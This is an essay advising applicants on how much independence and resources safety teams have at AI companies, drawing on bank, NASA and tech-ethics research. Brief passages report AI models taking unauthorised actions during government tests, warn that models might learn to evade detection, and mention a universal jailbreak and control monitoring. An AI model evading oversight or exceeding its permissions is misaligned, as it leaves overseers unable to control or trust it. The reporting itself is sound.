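*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) gives a less flattering account of risk officers. The paper, whose lead author was the sociologist Kim Pernell, examines the rise of risky derivatives at the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, but no more likely to use traditional ones. Pernell offers two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence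 in the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to maximise profits for a given level of risk. Other managers may also have relaxed once someone else was officially in charge of risk.

Both explanations could apply to AI companies. A safety head who joins the executive team by helping products ship faster may find it hard to argue for delaying them. An engineer who used to worry about misuse may stop because they assume the safeguards team will catch it.

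*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile some of these findings. It found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a committee, but lower risk at banks that had chosen to have one, especially if its members knew a lot about risk. Banks with voluntary committees had smaller losses on the worst days, though their share prices were more volatile overall. In interviews, committee chairs described real monitoring but said that work required by regulators took up much of their time.

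Having a risk post therefore seems to do little by itself. Banks that want strong risk management and have it tend to suffer fewer disasters, but nobody has established how much of that is due to the risk officer. The figures on reporting lines come from only 13 banks.

### NASA's safety offices

NASA's history has no control group, but it shows in more detail how dependence on a programme can weaken its safety staff. The space shuttle Columbia was lost with its crew of seven in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the piece of foam that had struck the shuttle.

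After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety chief who would report directly to NASA's head and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up a headquarters safety office within months, but its chief did not get that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes and centres for funding.

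Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990. In 1999 a review team found that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force found that nobody independent had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this solution was imperfect, but agreed that such an office should be able to stop launch preparations.

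NASA had put a safety chief near the top but left the people below in much the same position as before. An applicant to an AI company could easily make a similar mistake by asking only whom the head of safety reports to. If the product department pays for the applicant's own job, an independent boss three levels up may not help much.

In early briefings, NASA officials said that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. The investigators found instead that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis and said little when they should have objected. The officials may well have believed what they said, which is a reason to ask an employer for examples as well as its philosophy.

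Spaceflight Now reported that the investigators wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, and an independently funded safety office with direct authority over all shuttle safety programmes. These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from one organisation, and the investigators already knew that the flight had ended in disaster. Many earlier flights had landed safely under the same arrangements. The safety staff's lack of independence probably made an accident more likely, but we cannot tell from this case by how much.

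### The cost of distance

The Columbia investigation also gives a good reason to keep safety staff close to the people they advise. During the flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team studied the possible damage from the foam. The team had good leadership and the right expertise, but it had a vague mandate and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The investigators considered this isolation the most compelling reason communication was so poor. Moving these engineers further from the shuttle programme would not have solved that problem.

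Tom Jasper, chief operating officer of a bank in North Dakota, makes a similar complaint in Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*. He says banks should involve the risk officer at the beginning of a decision, not ask for a rubber stamp at the end. In the subtitle of *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions or business partners". Regulators want compliance champions, while guidance on corporate governance increasingly favours business partners. A compliance champion can risk being unpopular, but a business partner hears about plans earlier.

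The earlier leverage formula shows how these advantages can cancel out. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has ten launches a year, half of which raise a serious concern. In the product department, the reviewer learns of 80% of launches in time and changes the outcome in 15% of the cases they press. In an independent safety department, they learn of 40% in time and change the outcome in 30% of the cases they press. The calculation leaves out the next-best hire because it compares two positions for the same person.

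> Product: 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.6 decisions a year
>
> Safety: 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.6 decisions a year

The totals are equal, but the decisions behind them are probably different. A reviewer in product would mostly win cheap fixes, while one in safety would win more of the arguments over costly changes. Someone worried about everyday harms might reasonably prefer product, but someone worried about a rare catastrophe should probably prefer safety, since preventing one may require a long and expensive delay.

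Companies can also combine the two. If the reviewer stays in the safety department but joins product planning meetings, and so learns of 70% of launches in time, the total rises to 1.05. The main manager should be in safety and the secondary one in product. The opposite arrangement can look almost identical on an organisation chart, but it gives control of the reviewer's pay to the person whose launch the reviewer may need to delay.

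People who spend every day with a product team tend to absorb its priorities, even if they report to someone outside it. A company could reduce this risk by rotating reviewers between teams every year or two, though they would then know each product less well.

### What carries over to AI companies

In an AI company, as in a bank, the people who take risks for profit know more about those risks than the people who oversee them, and usually outrank the overseers too. But AI companies also differ from banks in large ways, some of which strengthen the overseers' position and some of which weaken it.

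Banks have years of data on loans that went bad, so a risk officer can compare forecasts with losses. An AI safety head who warns of a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so an executive can more easily dismiss the warning as speculation. This makes protection from an impatient manager more valuable. The lack of a record also makes it harder for a board to tell a good safety head from an overly pessimistic one.

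Regulators inspect banks and can demand changes. A bank's risk officer can tell the chief executive that an examiner will ask about a decision, even if the chief executive doesn't care about the risk itself. Oversight of AI companies is newer and less extensive, so their safety heads have less outside pressure to point to. An independent reporting line may therefore achieve less at an AI company than at a bank.

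Banks and AI companies also differ in who bears the losses. Aebi and colleagues measured success by share prices and profits, which fall when a bank's own bets go wrong. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who own no shares in the company. Directors who look after shareholders might therefore judge a bank's risks well but these risks poorly. Even at the banks, more independent boards did not produce better returns in the crisis, and in some comparisons returns were significantly worse, possibly because directors had pushed for profitable risks beforehand. Direct access to a board is most useful when its members care about the harm in question, as Paul Christiano's published views suggest he does at OpenAI.

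Whether independence causes safety matters less to a job candidate than to a regulator. A regulator who wants to make a careless company safer needs to know whether an independent safety head would improve it, and the Dodd-Frank results are discouraging. A candidate choosing between two employers can rely on the correlation. If cautious companies tend to give safety staff independence, independence is a reasonable sign of a cautious company, particularly if no law required it.

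An additional safety employee won't necessarily make the most difference at a cautious company, because its leaders might have made the same careful decisions anyway. That employee may have the most influence at a company whose leaders are undecided and whose safety staff are independent enough to press them. A candidate can't learn how to recognise such a company from statistical studies of banks.

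### Where the jobs sit at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies publish job titles more readily than organisation charts, so outsiders have to infer a lot about reporting lines from job adverts. The adverts suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic put similar work in different places. OpenAI's editor of safety reports belongs to Safety Systems, the department led by Saachi Jain. Anthropic advertises the equivalent job under "Research Operations", which suggests a manager on the research side. An editor in a research department is probably close to the people running the tests, but may have to challenge claims written by their manager's colleagues.

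Anthropic's adverts also suggest that its Safeguards department helps maintain the Usage Policy, since one of the jobs that do so has "Safeguards" in its title. If so, some of the people who write the rules for customers work alongside those who enforce them, rather than in a public affairs department. This seems a good arrangement, because enforcement staff are the first to learn that a rule does not work. However, a job title is weak evidence of who manages whom, and a recruiter can easily answer that question.

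Reporting lines are harder to establish for the people at the top. At OpenAI, the most important questions are whether Jain reports mainly to the chief executive, someone in research or someone responsible for products, and whether Jain can speak to the board's Safety and Security Committee without going through that manager. The Safety Advisory Group does not settle these questions, because its members presumably still report to their usual managers outside its meetings.

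A candidate at Anthropic should ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust its regular briefings and can meet the trustees alone. If so, the officer has something close to a secondary reporting line to an independent body. If the chief executive gives the briefings instead, the trustees hear about disagreements only when the chief executive chooses to mention them.

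Reporting lines also change without much notice. OpenAI's Safety Systems recently lost its previous head, and a new one can reorganise a department without changing anyone's title. Outsiders may miss such changes, as the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team suggests. Staff may keep the same duties but get a new manager with different priorities, so an applicant should ask when the reporting line above the post last changed and who asked for the change.

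## Budget, staff and testing time

Even with a sympathetic manager and the right to block a launch, a safety team needs people, computing power and time to find a product's problems. Product teams want the same things, so the safety team's share is evidence of how much the company's leaders value its work. It is better evidence than a mission statement because the company has to give up other uses of those resources.

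A team's headcount can mislead as a measure of its influence. An enforcement team might employ 300 people because a popular chatbot attracts a lot of abuse, yet none of them might have any say over the next launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can matter a great deal with few staff, because it advises the leaders who decide on launches. Headcounts are worth comparing only between teams that do the same work.

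A high salary is also easy to overrate as a sign of influence. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI evidently wanted a strong candidate, but the salary did not show how many people that candidate could hire.

### Promised, allocated and controlled budgets

Suppose a company announces that it will spend $5 million on outside safety testing next year. This is a promised budget, and leaders can still change their minds. In January the finance department assigns $3 million to the safety department. That money is allocated until the next budget round. The head of safety controls it only if they can hire a testing firm without asking anyone. If the product chief has to approve every contract above $50,000, the head of safety controls only the smaller contracts.

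A safeguards team may have six engineers on its organisation chart, but if the head of engineering can move them to a product that is running late, the team will probably lose them when it needs them most.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented gap between a promised and an allocated budget comes from OpenAI. In July 2023, the company announced a research team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means processing power) to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike wrote that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

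OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it never got close to the promised 20% of computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, but the lack of compute delayed its more ambitious ideas.

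Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Tech Brew reports that a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI was on schedule under the last of those readings when it closed the team, though few people who read the 2023 announcement would have guessed that such a small share could count as keeping the promise.

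Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also described his team as "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". He had just quit over a disagreement with the leadership, so he was not a neutral witness, but five of Kahn's sources supported his account. They said the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. If they are right, the team got less compute partly because it no longer had the one leader with enough standing to argue for it. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

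OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike publicly. They thanked him, said safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each model, and emphasised rigorous testing of models under development. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute what Leike had said about compute.

That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute safety research was getting. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, is a good model for a candidate because the second question is about a current figure. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge over multiple years, as NDTV reported, but it did not give the current share. In a 1 August post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*,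 Altman restated the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

This defence is partly fair. The 2023 announcement dedicated the compute to a problem, and said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But the problem was controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than safety work in general. Under the broader wording, the company could count filters on ChatGPT towards the total. The pledge covers only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which must be a small fraction of what it has now, so the company could still keep the literal promise with a small share of its current compute before the four years end in July 2027.

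Superalignment was a research team, and most non-research safety staff do not need thousands of chips. Their requests cost less, so leaders may refuse them less often. The case is still discouraging, because the team had a public promise of a specific amount of compute and a co-founder in charge, and a launch reviewer or policy manager almost never has either. Neither gave the team the right to draw on the compute. An enforcement manager who has been promised "all the engineering support you need" has a less specific commitment to cite if the engineers are not assigned.

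OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026 secure resources differently, by tying them to the amount of work being monitored. They require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. The monitoring uses about 20% of the monitored work's compute, and the match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. If researchers double the amount of monitored work, the monitoring has to roughly double too, without a safety manager having to argue for the increase at a quarterly meeting. The drawback is that safety staff cannot use this compute for anything else.

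### Time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, after spending six months testing GPT-4. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two more complaints. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how dangerous they could become in expert hands, but had done this only with older, weaker models. It also tested intermediate versions, called "checkpoints", that it then developed further.

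OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run overnight, but a less convincing one for the special versions, which need custom data and outside experts.

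The change was also less uniform than the headlines suggested. METR's work on o3, one of the models in question, took about three weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled that list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and a person spot-checked it. Some of its entries are below.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
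|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

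Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most kinds of serious risk. Every testing period in the table is shorter, but these periods are for outside testers, and a company's own staff usually have a model for longer. The table may also not be typical, because many system cards give no duration.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. Anthropic released the model on 5 February anyway. Anyone whose job is to arrange outside testing should ask what happens to the launch date if a tester says it needs another month.

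A longer testing period does not always mean a more careful company. In the survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said it gave an outside evaluator more than five weeks, the longest of any company that answered, but did not name its evaluators. Google DeepMind's longest period was between three and five weeks, and OpenAI's was between two and three. The same survey found that OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after broad use of the model inside the company, too late to protect against the risks of that use.

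Which version the testers see also matters. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on cyberattacks, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A launch manager with enough control over the schedule could do a lot of good by keeping a week free after the last fix for a second test.

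Sometimes a company cuts outside testing for safety reasons, but this still leaves a release with one less independent check. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without pre-release testing by the UK institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after its models took unauthorised actions during the institute's tests, which may help explain the gap.

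More testing days would not answer every question, either. METR (2026) warned in June that if future OpenAI models seemed to misbehave much less, this might be because they had learned to evade detection. It thought ordinary pre-release testing could not determine whether this had happened, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Staff who can grant that access may therefore improve a test more than staff who can give it more time.

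### Reviewers and launches

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how many people work in their safeguards and launch review teams, and the numbers go out of date quickly. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A candidate can learn more by asking how many reviewers the team has and how many launches they cover.

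Suppose eight reviewers each work 200 days a year and cover 40 launches:

> 8 × 200 ÷ 40 = 40 person-days per launch

| | Reviewers | Launches per year | Person-days per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Launches double | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| Two reviewers leave | 6 | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 6 | 80 | 15 |

If a company doubles its launches but keeps its safety team the same size, the team has half as much time for each review. A manager may therefore be telling the truth that the team has kept all its staff, even though it can do much less for each launch than before.

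Teams can protect testing time for the most important launches, up to a point. If ten of the 40 launches are major and get 100 person-days each, the other 30 get 20 each. But if launches double and 20 of them are major, those would need 2,000 person-days, and the team has 1,600. Even if it skipped every minor launch, it would have to cut each major review to 80 person-days. Better tools would help. If automated tests do half the work, 20 person-days cover what used to take 40.

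Busy periods also don't show up in annual averages. If ten of the launches fall in the month before a developer conference, each gets about 13 person-days. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years, wrote after resigning that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It would be better for a candidate to ask about the busiest month than the yearly total, since twelve reports in that time averages one every three and a half months, which might not have suggested a problem.

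### Questions about resources

The most useful question is probably who can reassign the team's staff. If a product executive can borrow reviewers without the safety head's consent, the team's real size is the number of people left during a rush. A candidate should ask when this last happened and how long the reviewers were away.

The candidate can also ask what the company cut last year. Almost every team loses something, so a manager who can name a cancelled project or an unfilled post, and explain who made the decision, is more believable than one who says resources have never been a problem. The Superalignment researchers could have answered this question precisely, because they knew which requests leaders had refused. If the team is new, the candidate can ask whether its posts are already funded or depend on the next quarterly round.

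The candidate should also ask whether the team can pay for outside testing, how much it can spend, and whose approval it needs. The tester also needs access to the right version of the model, and someone has to decide what the tester may publish. At OpenAI in 2025, evaluators needed the company's approval to publish pre-release work, and the company had the final say over what appeared in the system card. If the safety team can hire a tester but the product department decides when the tester gets the model, the product department still controls how much testing takes place.

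## Influence without formal authority

Most people in non-research safety jobs cannot stop a launch and control little money, so they have to persuade colleagues who are free to ignore them. In four studies published between 2019 and 2024, researchers interviewed about 90 people who did similar work at technology companies, mostly called AI ethics or responsible AI. Their accounts show how persuasion works from day to day, and how a company can employ a busy safety team without changing its products much.

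### Decoupling

Decoupling occurs when a policy or team exists on paper but does not change what the organisation does. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, traced it to outside pressure. Organisations adopt the departments and procedures that the public, the law or their peers expect, because they would look careless without them. Following the procedures strictly would often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the structure, avoid inspecting it closely and let staff carry on much as before.

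One of their examples is a hospital, which treats patients whether or not it cures them and tries to ignore data on cure rates. An AI company could similarly count the launches its safety team reviewed but never record how many the team changed.

A company might promise to review every launch and then review only a few, or it might review them all and ship the products unchanged. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) call the second pattern "means-ends" decoupling in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They think AI ethics is especially prone to it, because the results are hard to measure and the public would see an openly ignored policy as a moral failure. It is also harder to detect than skipped reviews, because the paperwork exists.

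Decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations generally act in good faith and informally sort out what the rules fail to coordinate, which is why these organisations value the ability to get along with others so highly. A hiring manager may sincerely but wrongly believe that the safety team matters.

### Measuring problems and fixing them

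Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked for this gap inside technology companies. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to businesses. Most were engineers, researchers, or product or project managers. Five were contractors or volunteers.

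The study focused on the people closest to the product, so it did not recruit from legal or policy teams. Its findings therefore apply better to launch reviewers and safeguards staff than to people who write usage policies or deal with governments.

The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires very little from a product team, while fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature the team wants to sell. One ethics team got its fairness metric, which measures how a product treats different groups of users, built into the platform engineers use to compare product versions, but a member said that "having people take action on it" was another matter.

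An applied scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but following them gave staff little control over the result.

One ethics team had some success before the release of a generative AI product. It wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the affected feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Staff without authority can evidently win some concessions, though probably not on what the product team values most.

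Many interviewees did not know how product teams had reached their decisions. This makes it hard for people in such jobs to judge their own influence, and harder still for a candidate outside the company. A survey cited by Ali and colleagues found that 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure is less damning than it sounds, because it includes auditors who had only one recommendation out of fifty not implemented as well as those who had all fifty not implemented.

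Some staff did not want the final say. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because they also have to consider cost and benefits to users. That argument is reasonable for many everyday trade-offs, but less persuasive when the people at risk are not customers, since a product manager has less reason to think about them.

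### Arguments that work on product teams

Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff had the most success when they presented a concern as a legal problem, a product flaw or a response to a public crisis.

The legal argument was the most effective. One interviewee advised using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. At some companies, legal and policy teams decided which products were high-risk and needed closer review. The study may understate what non-research safety staff can do, because it left out some of the people with the most influence.

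However, a team can let this argument determine what it works on. Several interviewees complained that their teams had shifted towards compliance and neglected other problems, such as explaining to users how a system reached its decisions. One felt that the team now served the company rather than the people who would use its products.

Safety staff can avoid a debate over values by arguing about product quality. One interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them build a better product. This approach works well when a chatbot invents facts, because customers dislike that too, but it works badly for problems that affect few users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform met resistance because such a small amount of content would not improve the product team's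 main metrics.

Companies give safety staff more freedom in a crisis. Staff could make heavier changes to a model during elections or public unrest, and one engineer's tool for sorting sensitive content in such periods grew into a broader project. But urgency also encourages crude fixes. A blocklist that one company introduced before public demonstrations of its new products broke other systems.

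Concerns that fitted none of these arguments rarely became a priority. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix had no near-term legal benefit and seriously hurt the product, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Staff knew this, and some narrowed their requests before making them, which is another reason to distrust a high acceptance rate.

The same limits would be a serious problem for work on catastrophic risks. A model that gives a weapons maker slightly better advice may please every ordinary customer, so a complaint about quality would have little effect. Waiting for a crisis would defeat the purpose of the job. Safety staff would have to rely on the law, or on an executive who cares about the risk for its own sake.

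### How far the studies agree

Earlier interviews describe a weaker position. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including three in legal jobs and four in policy, at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered their time on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted under outside pressure, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

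By 2023, some of Ahlawat's interviewees worked at companies with required reviews and named approvers. The work had probably become more established, but the samples differ too much to measure a trend.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but executives gave ethics staff little backing. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of someone's launch. Staff who objected felt they were risking their careers, and those from marginalised backgrounds often felt this most.

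*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) puts more weight on what people in the industry believe. It draws on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people, most of whom led teams and had some responsibility for ethics at large companies with offices in California. Many in the industry assumed that talented engineers could judge harms for themselves, that technology could solve social problems, and that the market would reward the best solutions. Ethics staff worked within these assumptions, so they tended to propose things that engineers already liked, such as checklists and software tools. If this is right, giving the staff more authority would solve only part of the problem.

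These four studies support one another less than independent ones would, because the later ones build on the earlier ones and share some of their theory, and at least three found interviewees partly through personal referrals. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The effect on the results is unclear, since frustrated staff may be keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements. Companies also rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so outsiders hear less about the successes.

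None of the four studies focuses on companies that build the most capable models, and all their interviews predate those companies' current frameworks. The studies are therefore better evidence of how informal influence works than of how much of it a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic has today.

### What product managers think they can decide

Ethics staff often described product managers as the people with the power to say yes or no. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. Google funded the study, and a large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees.

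The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. They did not see themselves as independent gatekeepers who could stop a product on ethical grounds. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the issue. One described the many teams and the bureaucracy that a product passes through, and trusted that colleagues had approved it.

This leaves a gap in responsibility that people may not notice. A launch reviewer thinks the product manager decides, the product manager thinks a more senior manager decides, and the senior manager may not hear about the matter because neither of them raised it. But the study relied on the managers' own accounts and did not observe them at work. They had a motive to understate their power, since people with less power deserve less blame.

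In the survey, about 80% of respondents had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly. The most common step was protecting data privacy (47%), and the least common was adversarial testing (14%), in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Managers could act on their own when a step needed few resources, but resource-intensive steps such as audits and bias tests were more common where the company offered clear incentives.

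In the survey, the odds of doing adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high among people whose company had a policy on generative AI. The headline result, that some practices were up to 14 times more likely under the right conditions, overstates the difference because it treats odds as probabilities. If 4% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 38% of people with one did, which is roughly nine times the share. The survey also doesn't show that policies cause testing, because a company that takes the subject seriously is likely to have both. Only about half of the respondents were product managers, and many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail.

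Even so, the study is encouraging for people who write policy. If product managers follow standards set by their superiors, someone who gets one sentence into the company's usage policy may influence dozens of them without persuading each one. A reviewer who has persuaded only a product manager may still need approval from that manager's boss.

### How influence grows and disappears

Informal influence usually begins with personal trust. In a study by Ali and colleagues, someone in trust and safety described asking who had the most sway on a product team, so that the right people would be at a presentation. Staff in the study by Rakova and colleagues often depended on a network of such relationships to deal with ethical conflicts at all. Trust takes a long time to build. Staff can use it up by asking for too much, and a reorganisation can destroy it suddenly. One intern had three bosses in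 three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried.

A trusted reviewer hears about plans early, when they are easier to change. Several of Ali's interviewees had good experiences when they joined a product during its design, but teams often came to them after training the model, just before launch. Some staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study kept track of plans by working inside an engineering department, but they could lose sight of a product when its managers kept the release date secret or didn't give them proper access. One team had to write its own software to collect data from its company's product because the version it could access didn't match what users saw.

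Staff rely less on personal favours when their review is a required step before release. At one company the review began as an optional service, and staff were "banging on virtual doors" to find teams that would use it. Product teams got used to the process, the reviewers learned what worked, and leaders eventually made it compulsory. Where these reviews were well established, senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best results.

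When a review becomes compulsory, the reviewers' success rate may fall even as their influence grows. In an invented example, a company has ten launches a year, and half of them raise a serious concern. When review is optional, reviewers see four launches, all from teams that want advice, and change the outcome in 40% of the cases where they press a concern. When it is compulsory, they also see the other six, from reluctant teams, and succeed in 15% of those cases.

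> Optional: 4 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.8 decisions a year
>
> Compulsory: 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 1.25 decisions a year

The overall success rate drops from 40% to 25%, but the reviewers change about 50% more decisions. A manager who looked only at the success rate would think the new system had failed.

A release step can lose its effect even if the company keeps it. Product teams may promise to fix a problem in a later release and then put it off again. People may also rely on a review and stop looking for problems themselves, as Pernell suspected bank managers did once someone else was officially in charge of risk. A director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because launches already went through a review. Yet academics had publicly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias several times.

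Reusable tools can outlast the people who made them. The usual method was to build a test for one product, show that it worked, then add it to the systems that every engineer used. Some teams did the same with filters for harmful content, so other departments no longer had to write their own. Engineers may ignore a tool that gives a score but no pass mark. They kept asking Ali's interviewees whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. A tool also loses value when a new product creates a danger it was not designed to measure.

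Metcalf and colleagues are warier of such tools than Ahlawat and colleagues. They fear that a completed checklist gives an "illusion of completion" and discourages people from thinking about harms that are not on it. Both views seem right for different problems. A standard filter is a sensible way to catch a well-understood abuse that appears in every product, but a new kind of AI agent needs someone to ask what the old tests would miss. Ahlawat and colleagues usefully suggest counting how often a company approves an update that exceeds the limit on a safety metric. If it approves most of these updates, the limit has little effect on its decisions.

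An executive sponsor can get staff for the team, make a release step compulsory and support a fix that the product department opposes. Ahlawat and her co-authors thought a sponsor mattered more for new procedures than for new tools, because two willing engineering teams can often adopt a tool without asking anyone senior. But a sponsor can leave, lose an internal struggle or change priorities when money is short. Companies laid off several of the interviewees shortly before or after their interviews, and one said that leaders could wipe out such a team's work overnight. Even a co-founder may not be a secure sponsor. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly found it harder to get computing power after co-founder Ilya Sutskever lost his standing at the company.

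### Law as a source of influence

The legal argument was the strongest in these interviews, so new AI laws could do more for safety staff than a new job title. One such law is *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on the largest of these companies.

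California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier safety framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Before releasing a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of one, a developer must also publish a transparency report. Companies must report safety incidents as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

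These duties give a framework manager another argument to use in meetings. Suppose the framework promises a certain test before release, and the product team wants to launch without it. The manager can say that launching would break the company's word and may also break the law, and the legal department has a reason to agree.

New York's RAISE Act will have a similar effect from 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks, and to report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could eventually give staff more precise requirements to cite than the Act does.

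A duty to follow a framework is different from a duty to make a safe product. The California law requires a company to describe how it approaches certain subjects, but the company chooses much of the approach. A reviewer who finds a danger in a model that the framework does not cover may have no breach to cite. A company that removes a promise from its framework also removes the legal duty to keep it. The law may also make frameworks vaguer, because a careful lawyer will prefer "may" to "must" once a broken promise has legal consequences.

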